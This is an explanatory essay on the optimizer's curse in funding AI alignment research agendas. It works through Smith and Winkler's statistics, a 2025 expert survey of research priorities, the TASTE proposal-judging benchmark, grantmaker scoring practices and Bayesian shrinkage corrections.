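# Selection bias in choosing AI alignment research agendas

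## Why the research agenda that looks best tends to disappoint

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. The field has no agreed method, so researchers follow several lines of work, or agendas, that people can fund or join. In interpretability, researchers try to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge assess answers that are too hard to check unaided. There is not enough money or talent for every agenda, so people choose among them using rough estimates of what each would achieve. The agenda with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

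Suppose a funder has a fixed sum of money, several agendas, and one estimate of each agenda's promise, meaning the good it would do if it received that sum. Nobody observes promise directly. Smith and Winkler (2006), who named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, treat the true value of an option as the figure an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The available estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while the true value might cost millions to calculate.

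The gap between the two is random error, or noise. Statisticians measure its usual size by the standard deviation, written σ. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds are smaller than σ and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repeated assessments, though any single estimate can still be badly wrong.

### Three agendas of equal promise

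Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. (Zero is only a reference point and could stand for whatever the funder's money would achieve elsewhere.) The analyst estimates each option separately, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

Now the funder picks the agenda with the highest of the three estimates. That estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so the chosen agenda looks better than it is seven times in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since every agenda is worth zero, all of that is error. The average amount by which the chosen agenda's estimate exceeds its true value is the expected disappointment. It is proportional to the noise, so if σ were 20 units of whatever the funder cares about, the expected disappointment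 would be 17.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v)ⁿ, which shrinks with each added option. So the highest estimate tends to rise as n grows, but more and more slowly. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, the expected disappointment is 0.56σ with two options, 1.03σ with four and 1.54σ with ten. With 30 it is about 2σ, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). If all the agendas are equally good, a funder who compares 30 instead of three doesn't get a better one, but overestimates the winner by far more.

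The result does not depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let c be the option the funder chooses and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b. The right-hand one holds because the funder chose c for having the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as large as V_b. The last term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The first term is the disappointment, so its average cannot be negative.

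The proof does not require independent errors either, although independence affects the size of the effect. Suppose two agendas are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by half that amount on average. If the two errors are always identical, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and its average error is zero. The errors in estimates of alignment agendas probably fall between these two cases. A wrong assumption about how soon very capable AI will arrive, for example, could raise or lower several estimates together, and a shared error like that does not change which agenda ranks higher.

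### When one agenda really is better

Disappointment is greatest when the agendas are equally promising, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler therefore set the three true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the standard deviation of the noise at 1, so the best agenda beats the next by Δ standard deviations of the noise.

The figures that the 2006 paper printed for this case are wrong, and they still circulate in copies and lecture notes. An error in the simulation had made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the disappointment figures; the chances of picking the best option had been right all along. A selection of the corrected results:

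| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2, but the correct figures are 0.54 and 0.21. A gap as large as the noise therefore removes about a third of the problem, whereas the uncorrected figures suggest it removes nearly all of it.

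When Δ = 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, but the agenda behind it has an average true promise of about 0.68. With perfect information, the funder would choose the best agenda on the list, which is worth 1. On average, the funder therefore loses about 0.32 by choosing wrongly and overestimates the chosen agenda by about 0.54.

The funder's expected disappointment and the expected loss from picking the wrong agenda can move in opposite directions. Expected disappointment is largest when the agendas are equally good, yet the funder then loses nothing, because any other pick would have done equally well. A disappointing result therefore doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

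Disappointment matters even when the choice itself was sound, mostly because funders use the estimate for more than ranking. They also use it to compare the winner with a minimum standard for funding, or with keeping the money for next year, and to decide how much to give. An estimate inflated by half a standard deviation can lead them to fund an agenda whose true promise falls below the standard. Disappointment also reduces trust. Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may help explain why decision makers are sceptical of analysts' results, since recommended options keep falling short even though no one has deliberately distorted the numbers.

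The agenda that looks best tends to disappoint on average, over many choices. An agenda's results also depend on luck after the decision, so a single overestimated agenda may still do very well. A funder that makes one large choice in a decade will not see the pattern in its own record.

### Where the idea came from

The auction version came first, in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to explain why companies were earning so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. They reckoned that the Gulf had paid less than "the local credit union" since 1950, as Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it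 bids for and still be too high for the ones it wins. A later modelling paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, supported this hypothesis and extended it to more cases.

The evidence from the leases is mixed. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with 62% of the tracts dry. Another team, using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, concluded that the firms would have made money, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

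Brown (1974) applied the argument outside auctions in a short note in the *Journal of Finance*. A firm adopts projects with high forecasts and drops those with low ones, so the forecasts for adopted projects will look too optimistic afterwards. Harrison and March (1984) studied the difference between what a decision maker expected and what happened, which they called postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler gave the effect its current name, calculated its size and proposed a correction. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently made much the same point in a 2007 paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". Gelman says in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that other researchers have cited that paper three times in 20 years, which he blames partly on its title.

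### Optimism, auctions and Goodhart's law

People who work on an agenda usually think well of it, and a funder who relies on their estimates will often be disappointed for that reason alone. Such estimates are biased upward before anyone chooses, whereas the optimizer's curse occurs even when estimates are unbiased. In principle, a funder could distinguish the two by looking at the agendas it rejected. Advocates' optimism inflates the estimates of those agendas too, but under the curse alone, they are on average better than they looked. In the example with three equal options, the errors average zero overall, so if the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high, the two losers' estimates are about 0.42 too low on average. In practice, funders seldom find out what a rejected agenda would have achieved.

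Transport researchers have argued over why projects disappoint. In a series of papers, Flyvbjerg and associates found that infrastructure projects cost more and delivered less than planners had forecast, and blamed deliberate misrepresentation by the developers. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Developers may still have misrepresented their projects, since both causes can operate at once, but the record of completed projects alone can't prove it. The same is true of an alignment researcher whose funded agenda fell short.

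If every advocate exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the funder would pick the same agenda. Uneven exaggeration shifts the ranking in favour of whoever exaggerates most.

The winner's curse in auctions is a closer analogy. Many bidders estimate the value of one object, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. A funder estimates the value of many agendas and picks the one that looks best. The effect is similar in that the highest estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates aren't optimistic on average. Thaler describes 48 auctions that Bazerman and Samuelson ran with business students at Boston University, selling jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

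But a bidder in an auction has rivals, which changes both the harm and the remedy. Thaler separates two versions of the winner's curse: the winner may pay more than the object is worth, or may still make a profit but a smaller one than expected. Only the second, milder version applies to a funder choosing alone, because it does not have to outbid anyone. A bidder protects itself by bidding lower, especially when it has many competitors. The funder should instead lower its expectation of the agenda it chose, by more if it compared many agendas.

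Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The standard example comes from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Similarly, if alignment researchers learned that a funder ranked agendas by how many papers they produced, they could split one result into four papers, and the count would lose whatever connection it had with an agenda's promise. The optimizer's curse doesn't require anyone to respond to the measure. If a funder rated a dozen agendas in secret, the top rating would still tend to be too high, because the ratings contained errors before the funder ranked them.

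Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse can occur together, and some writers on AI alignment call the combination "Goodhart's curse". The two problems need different responses, though. Keeping the scoring rule secret may help against Goodhart's law, but it does nothing about the optimizer's curse.

### Choosing by estimates and choosing at random

When estimates are equally noisy, a funder does better on average by choosing the agenda with the highest estimate than by drawing lots, even though that estimate is the one most likely to be inflated. In the Δ = 1 case above, choosing the highest estimate yields an average promise of 0.68, while a random draw yields zero. Gelman makes the general point that the person choosing need not be making bad decisions, and that the error is in the naive estimate of how well those decisions will turn out.

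In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal ran a larger version as a simulation of charity evaluation. The true effects of 30 interventions averaged zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimates had noise of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. But the intervention with the top estimate was actually the best one slightly more than half the time, compared with one time in 30 for a random pick. Eliasson and Fosgerau reached a similar conclusion from a database of transport projects. In their examples, the ratio of benefits to costs remained a useful way to choose projects even when both were highly uncertain.

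The suspicion is more justified when some estimates are much noisier than others. titotal next made half of the interventions "speculative", with the same spread of true effects but four times the noise. The highest estimate now belonged to a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and in most runs that was the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative half and choosing the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. Choosing the highest overall still beat choosing at random, which would have saved no one on average.

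With some mixtures of options, though, picking the one with the highest estimate can do worse than picking at random. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay describes ten boxes of coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Someone who picks a box at random gets the 50 coins one time in ten, but someone who always picks the highest label gets them only about one time in twenty, because at least one of the nine noisy labels is nearly always above 50.

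Denrell and Liu (2012) studied this kind of reversal in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, and found that it occurs, roughly, when reliability varies enough between options. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises AI safety research as a possible case, since its value is much less certain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor households. The same problem could arise within alignment. An agenda with years of published results is easier to assess than one that exists mainly as an argument, so if both are ranked together, the second could more easily come first by mistake. Smith and Winkler's correction marks down noisy estimates more than precise ones, so a funder using it needs to know how noisy each estimate is.

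## Estimating an agenda's promise and how noisy the estimate is

Two people may rate the same agenda differently because one has misjudged it or because they answered different questions. Only misjudgement is noise, so a funder who wants to measure noise must first ask every rater the same question. That question must specify the outcome that counts, the amount of money, the time span, and how the money would otherwise be spent.

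An agenda's promise depends on the outcome a funder wants, because agendas address different dangers. Someone who worries about AI systems too capable for people to supervise may rate debate highly, while someone who worries about criminals misusing today's chatbots may not, and both may be right by their own standard. Promise also depends on the amount of money, because an agenda with twenty competent researchers might use $1 million well but $50 million badly. A two-year horizon favours work that is nearly finished over work that needs a decade. A grant achieves little if another funder would have paid for the same work, and even a useful grant is a mistake if the money would have done more elsewhere.

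Some grantmakers have suggested a common unit, the micro-doom, which is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. A project that lowered the probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. Nobody can measure a micro-doom, but people who disagree about a project's value in micro-dooms are at least estimating the same quantity.

### The 2025 survey of research priorities

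*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) fixed most of these terms in advance. The team, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed 105 sub-areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment. They invited 515 researchers to rate the sub-areas, and 53 (about 10%) responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Those researchers gave 546 assessments, or about five per sub-area.

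Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving a sub-area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score" of at most 25.

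Some of the results:

| Rank | Sub-area | Promise score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
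| 4 | Oversight of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detection of latent capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 32 | Debate | 14.35 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| 44 | Access control | 13.06 | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| 76 | Loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

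The top-ranked sub-area is forecasting which abilities will appear as AI models grow. Feature and circuit analysis is a branch of interpretability, and loss landscape analysis is mathematical work on how training arrives at its solutions.

The ranking covers only 76 sub-areas because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had fewer than three ratings for importance or for tractability. They dropped every sub-area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of how well AI systems can do AI research themselves. A missing sub-area may still be excellent, since it was dropped only because too few respondents chose to rate it.

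The fixed sum and time span affect the order a good deal. Access control, or securing the ways people and programs reach a model, has one of the highest importance ratings in the survey but ranks 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. A funder with $200 million and ten years could reasonably rank it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put such work at a disadvantage and list it separately as a long-term opportunity.

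The survey asked respondents to judge the effect of an extra $10 million, but it did not specify how the money would otherwise be used or ask whether another funder would soon provide it. The promise score is also hard to interpret as an amount of good. Importance is about solving a problem completely, while tractability is about making progress on it, so their product does not estimate how much harm $10 million would prevent. Respondents could also "strongly agree" that a sub-area is important whether they think it could prevent a thousand deaths or a billion. If agendas differ in value by factors of ten or a hundred, a five-point scale hides most of the difference.

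### Measuring noise from separate ratings

Even with the question settled, people who rate the same agenda will give different numbers, and their disagreement offers a way to measure the noise. Several people rate the agenda without seeing each other's answers. If the standard deviation of the individual ratings is s, and k people gave them independently, the noise in their average is

σ = s/√k.

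Four raters halve the noise of one, and it takes sixteen to halve it again.

O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings (the square of s) for the sub-areas with the most and least agreement. For oversight of AI agents, the variance for importance was 0.50 with nine raters, so s is 0.71 and σ is 0.24. For feature and circuit analysis, it was 2.95 with seven raters, so s is 1.72, which is a wide spread on a five-point scale, and σ is 0.65.

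Multiplying the two averages combines their errors. With I and T for average importance and tractability, the noise in the promise score is roughly

σ_P = √(T²σ_I² + I²σ_T²),

if the errors in the two averages are independent. This gives 1.4 points for the oversight of AI agents and 2.9 for feature and circuit analysis. If people who are generous about importance are also generous about tractability, the noise is larger. Only 2.1 points separate first place from fifth, so a noise of 1.4 in a sub-area with unusually strong agreement leaves the order at the top very uncertain.

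The formula fails for the top-ranked sub-area. All three of its importance ratings were 5, so s and the calculated noise are both zero, which would make it the most precisely known sub-area in the survey. But three people can easily agree by chance. A better method is to pool the disagreement across many agendas and use one typical s for all of them. If s is 1 point, a plausible round figure given the published variances, the noise is 0.58 for an average of three ratings and 0.25 for an average of sixteen. Because the scale ends at 5, an average of 5.00 can only equal or exceed the average a large panel would have given.

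If a fourth person had rated the importance of forecasting new abilities at 3 ("neutral"), its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.1, moving it from first place to joint fourth. The same extra rating would have lowered the promise score of detecting latent capabilities, which had 16 raters, by only about a third of a point.

In the full results, average importance varies more among sub-areas with few ratings, which is the pattern noise produces. It ranges from 2.00 to 5.00 among the eight sub-areas with three importance ratings, and from 2.90 to 4.38 among the fourteen with ten or more. The eight sub-areas with three ratings rank 1, 2, 12, 68, 70, 74, 75 and 76, so none is in the large middle of the list.

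Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between topics. Ratings between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so noise alone should give averages of three independent ratings a standard deviation of at most 1.15. The eight averages have a standard deviation of 1.35. Five of the eight belong to the theory of machine learning, which may well do less than weapons evaluations to prevent severe harm within a few years. The same few people may also have rated all five, since respondents chose a whole category and then went through its sub-areas. If so, one severe rater would have lowered all five averages. Such shared errors need separate treatment because s/√k assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent.

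### How far expert judges agree

The survey asked about broad fields, but funders more often compare written proposals, and researchers have studied agreement on those for longer, mostly in medicine. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques, so an application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on its content. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses did not give similar scores, although they all had the same instructions.

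But the institutes had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used real reviews from two organisations and found that reviewers agreed well across the full range of submissions, but that agreement often fell to about zero among the best ones. Reviewers who can tell strong proposals from weak ones may still be unable to rank the strong ones.

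A funder choosing among alignment agendas has usually already discarded the ideas that nobody takes seriously. The remaining agendas differ little in promise, but the estimates of their promise are as noisy as before. The optimizer's curse is most severe under these conditions.

For alignment, the best evidence on agreement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals by comparing their judgements with those of humans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

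Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement with the other pair, which was 49% afterwards. Only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion did clearly better than chance, at 68%, but there were just 65 such comparisons.

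A standard formula turns these percentages into noise. Let ρ be the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between proposals. If real values and independent errors both follow the normal curve, two raters prefer the same proposal with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Agreement of 53% implies that ρ is about 0.09, which makes the noise in one person's rating about three times as large as the typical real difference. Because the 53% comes from 370 comparisons, ρ could be anywhere from zero to 0.25. Agreement of 68% implies a ρ of about 0.54. Averaging k independent raters raises the share of variance due to real differences from ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.09, a funder would need about ten raters per proposal, as many as TASTE had in total, before real differences contributed as much to the average as noise does.

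These figures may overstate the noise in a funder's decisions. A reader of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A funder may spend weeks on a large grant. The three proposals for each question also came from the same model and passed the same filters, so they may have been close in quality, as Pier's applications were.

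The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on them at 77%. They kept only clear cases, in which one researcher, with strong confidence and after discussion, had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A funder torn between its first and second choices faces a closer decision than most of these. The 77% is also an indirect estimate, because the scores it compares may come from two different people. The 83% reported in their summary counts only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

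Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading and a literature search would remove much of that noise. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and many of those can't be settled before the research is done. A further 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. A funder can reduce this kind of disagreement by specifying the outcome beforehand.

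AI models would be a cheap source of extra ratings if their judgement were good enough. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human label on 60% of the 92 pairs, but on only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting. The other models were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The comparison with people is a little unfair, as a TASTE researcher conceded to a reader, because the human labels came after a discussion and the models had none. Even so, adding these models to a funder's panel would mostly add noise.

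### Researchers who rate their own field

The natural people to ask about an agenda are those who work on it, but they have already chosen it over others. Suppose two agendas are equally good, and each researcher estimates both, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and joins the one that looks better. Smith and Winkler's calculations for two options show that researchers would overrate the agenda they joined by 0.56σ on average. They would underrate the one they turned down by the same amount.

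Asking more members reduces the noise in the average but not the 0.56σ bias, since every member joined because the agenda looked good to them.

Researchers on some agendas will overrate their own agenda more than researchers on others do, which changes how the agendas rank. Suppose a speculative agenda and an established one are equally good, but people's errors in judging the speculative one are twice as large. Those who join the speculative agenda then overrate it by 1.43σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors for the established agenda, while those who join the established one overrate it by only 0.36σ. A survey of each agenda's members would therefore rate the speculative one well above the established one.

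Self-selection can also hide much of a real difference. If the noise is again equal and one agenda is better by σ, about a quarter of researchers will still join the worse one, and they are the people who overrated it most. They overrate it by 0.92σ on average, while members of the better agenda overrate theirs by 0.29σ. When each group rates only its own field, the true gap of σ therefore appears as 0.37σ.

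O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who may have been inclined to overrate their own fields. They started with first authors whose papers they had picked as examples of each sub-area, and they asked respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise. They hoped this would spread any bias more evenly across fields, which it would if respondents in every field overrated their own to a similar degree. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents had favoured their own work.

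They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one research direction 4 or higher on both importance and tractability, and call this a strong signal for funders. Self-selection would produce much the same result, since few people choose to work on something they think is neither important nor tractable.

Some of the ratings do not fit the simple model. The three people who rated loss landscape analysis gave it an average importance of 2.00, and the ten who rated causal incentives, a mathematical approach to what AI systems have reason to do, gave it 2.90. People join a field because of a supervisor, a job offer or curiosity as well as its expected effect on AI risk, and the less the expected effect matters to their choice, the smaller the bias. The bias is 0.56σ if they choose on expected effect alone.

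In the model, averaging the ratings of everyone who faced the choice, including those who went elsewhere, removes the bias. Real outsiders know less about a field, so their ratings are noisier, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies keep raters within their narrow areas of expertise. A funder could ask both members of an agenda and outsiders to rate it, then compare the averages. If members rate it far higher, either they know something that outsiders don't or they joined because they had overestimated it. Asking for their reasons may show which.

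### How AI safety funders judge grants

All of this requires a funder to write down its ratings. Critics say that AI safety funders mostly decide by informal judgement. The most detailed complaint comes from the former head of an advocacy group that several of the large funders had turned down. This person had earlier spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, which used published scoring rules and averaged the ratings of independent judges. The rejection letters from AI safety funders contained no scores, and the applicant could not tell how the funders had compared advocacy with research. A rejected applicant has an obvious interest in the matter, and the complaint concerned policy work, but some of the same funders also pay for alignment research.

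The charge is only partly right. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest of these funders, had published a list of considerations for such grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them as a whole without a formula. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold.

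Grantmakers have given several reasons against explicit scoring. One is that applicants would chase the targets, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if meetings earned points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but a funder can record scores while keeping its scoring rules private. Another is that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate well that funders can only make a qualitative best guess. If so, the estimates are very noisy, which gives the funder more reason to measure the noise. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles and so has no common criteria. Judges with different principles are less likely to make the same mistakes, but if they apply different standards, differences between their scores reflect disagreement about goals as well as errors of judgement.

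In *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund compares its approach to venture capital. A niche policy proposal may have no effect or may influence national governments, and the fund thinks such bets are worth making. This is a fair objection to a five-point scale, on which a small chance of enormous success looks mediocre. A score in micro-dooms avoids this problem, since a 1% chance of averting 10,000 micro-dooms counts as 100.

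Formal scoring also has limits. Pier's reviewers used the same scale and instructions and still did not agree. A rubric can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, for example if it has every judge score agendas by counting papers.

The more practical obstacle is that funders have far too few staff to get ten independent ratings for every proposal. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025, has about 70 staff for this work, and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation expected to give $250 million with a staff of two. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can vet the options.

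A funder could measure the noise in its ratings by picking one application in ten at random and having a second person score it without seeing the first score. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates s², the variance of the noise in a single rating. If scores on a scale from −5 to +5 typically differed by 2 points, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold has ranged from 2.0 to 2.9, so with that much noise, an application near the threshold could easily pass or fail depending on who read it.

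## Shrinking the estimates before comparing them

A funder that knows roughly how noisy its estimates are can correct them before acting on them. Smith and Winkler proposed moving each estimate towards the value the funder would have expected before assessing that agenda, with noisier estimates moved further. They called this method, which statisticians know as shrinkage, "disciplined skepticism".

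To correct an estimate V with noise σ, the funder also needs a prior, which is their belief about an agenda's value before seeing its estimate. The prior has a mean m, the value of a typical agenda on the list, and a spread τ, the standard deviation of the agendas' true values around m. People disagree about how to choose a prior when evidence is scarce, but assuming the funder already knows m and τ makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

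### Deriving the correction

Write μ for an agenda's true value, and let the corrected value be a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean, wV + (1 − w)m. Its error splits into two parts:

wV + (1 − w)m − μ = w(V − μ) − (1 − w)(μ − m).

Here V − μ is the error in the estimate, which has variance σ², and μ − m is the amount by which this agenda really differs from a typical one, which has variance τ². If the two are unrelated, the average squared error is

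w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

A large w lets in more noise, while a small w ignores more of what makes the agenda unusual. The sum is smallest when wσ² = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight, called the shrinkage factor, is

B = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

and the corrected value is

m + B(V − m).

B is the share of an estimate's distance from m that the funder should keep. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the true values, the funder keeps half. If the noise's standard deviation is three times as large, the funder keeps a tenth.

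So far the argument shows only that B is the best weight for a weighted average. When true values and errors both follow the normal curve, Bayes' theorem gives a stronger result. The probability of each possible μ, once the funder has seen V, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting V if μ were true:

exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²].

Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal curve, with mean m + B(V − m) and variance Bσ². The corrected value is therefore the average true value of all agendas that would receive the estimate V.

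Suppose a typical agenda would avert 100 micro-dooms with a given grant, and τ is 30. An analyst whose estimates have a standard error of 30 puts one agenda at 160. B is then one half, so the corrected value is 130, halfway between 160 and 100.

B, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between safety proposals, was about 9% for a single rater in the TASTE study. A funder relying on one such rater should therefore keep only about 9% of the distance between a proposal's score and the average.

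### Why the corrected winner does not disappoint

Suppose the funder has corrected every estimate on its list, so that each agenda's corrected value equals its average true value given the estimates. Because the funder chooses using the estimates alone, its choice adds no information about the true values. The chosen agenda's average true value therefore still equals its corrected value, and the expected disappointment is zero.

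The argument holds for any method of choosing from the estimates, even a bad one. Quoting the corrected value prevents disappointment whichever agenda the funder chooses, and choosing the agenda with the highest corrected value also gives the funder the best one it can expect to get.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove the same result for online experiments. They work at Meta, which tests product changes on randomly chosen groups and launches those that do well. If each change is a fresh draw from the prior, a company that has shrunk its estimates needs no further adjustment for having launched only the winners. It does need an adjustment if it tests a single change many times and counts only the tests that succeeded. Similarly, if an advocate commissions five assessments of one alignment agenda and shows the funder only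 the most favourable, shrinking that assessment as if it were the only one would correct it too little.

The guarantee also holds only on average over agendas drawn from the prior. The correction lowers high estimates for exceptional agendas as well as those inflated by luck. In the example above, an agenda that really would avert 160 micro-dooms would receive a corrected value of 130 on average. The funder has to accept this because it can't distinguish that agenda from more ordinary ones with inflated estimates.

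### How much a funder still gains by selecting

With ten agendas and τ and σ both equal to 1, differences between the agendas and errors in the estimates each add 1 to the variance of the estimates. Their variance is then 2 and their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning agenda's estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above m. Since B is one half, the winning agenda's true value averages 1.09 above m.

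Half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and the rest is noise. A funder choosing at random would get m on average, and one with perfect information would get 1.54 more. Choosing by the noisy estimates therefore achieves 71% of that gain.

The calculation generalises. If eₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's true value averages

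m + eₙτ√B.

Perfect information would give m + eₙτ, so the funder captures a share √B of the possible gain. When B is small, √B is much larger than B, so even poor estimates are useful. If B is 0.09, as for a single rater in the TASTE study, the funder captures 30% of the gain.

Comparing more agendas also increases the gain, provided the agendas really differ. *How much do you believe your results*, an essay about randomised trials, gives an example with 2,000 interventions whose true quality and measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate would be about 4.9, and the true quality of that intervention would be about 2.4. It is overestimated by more than the winner among ten would be, but it is also more than twice as good.

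When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction moves each one the same proportion of the way towards m, so the ranking doesn't change. The corrected figures still matter if the winner has to meet a minimum standard. If that standard were 1.5 above m, a winner with the average estimate of 2.18 above m would seem to pass, but its corrected value of 1.09 above m would fall short.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

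Unequal noise can change which agenda comes first. Keep the prior of 100 micro-dooms with a spread of 30, and compare two agendas:

| | Estimate | Noise σ | Factor B | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established agenda | 150 | 15 | 0.8 | 140 |
| Speculative agenda | 190 | 60 | 0.2 | 118 |

The speculative agenda loses its lead of 40 and ends up 22 behind. It would have needed an estimate of 300 to draw level.

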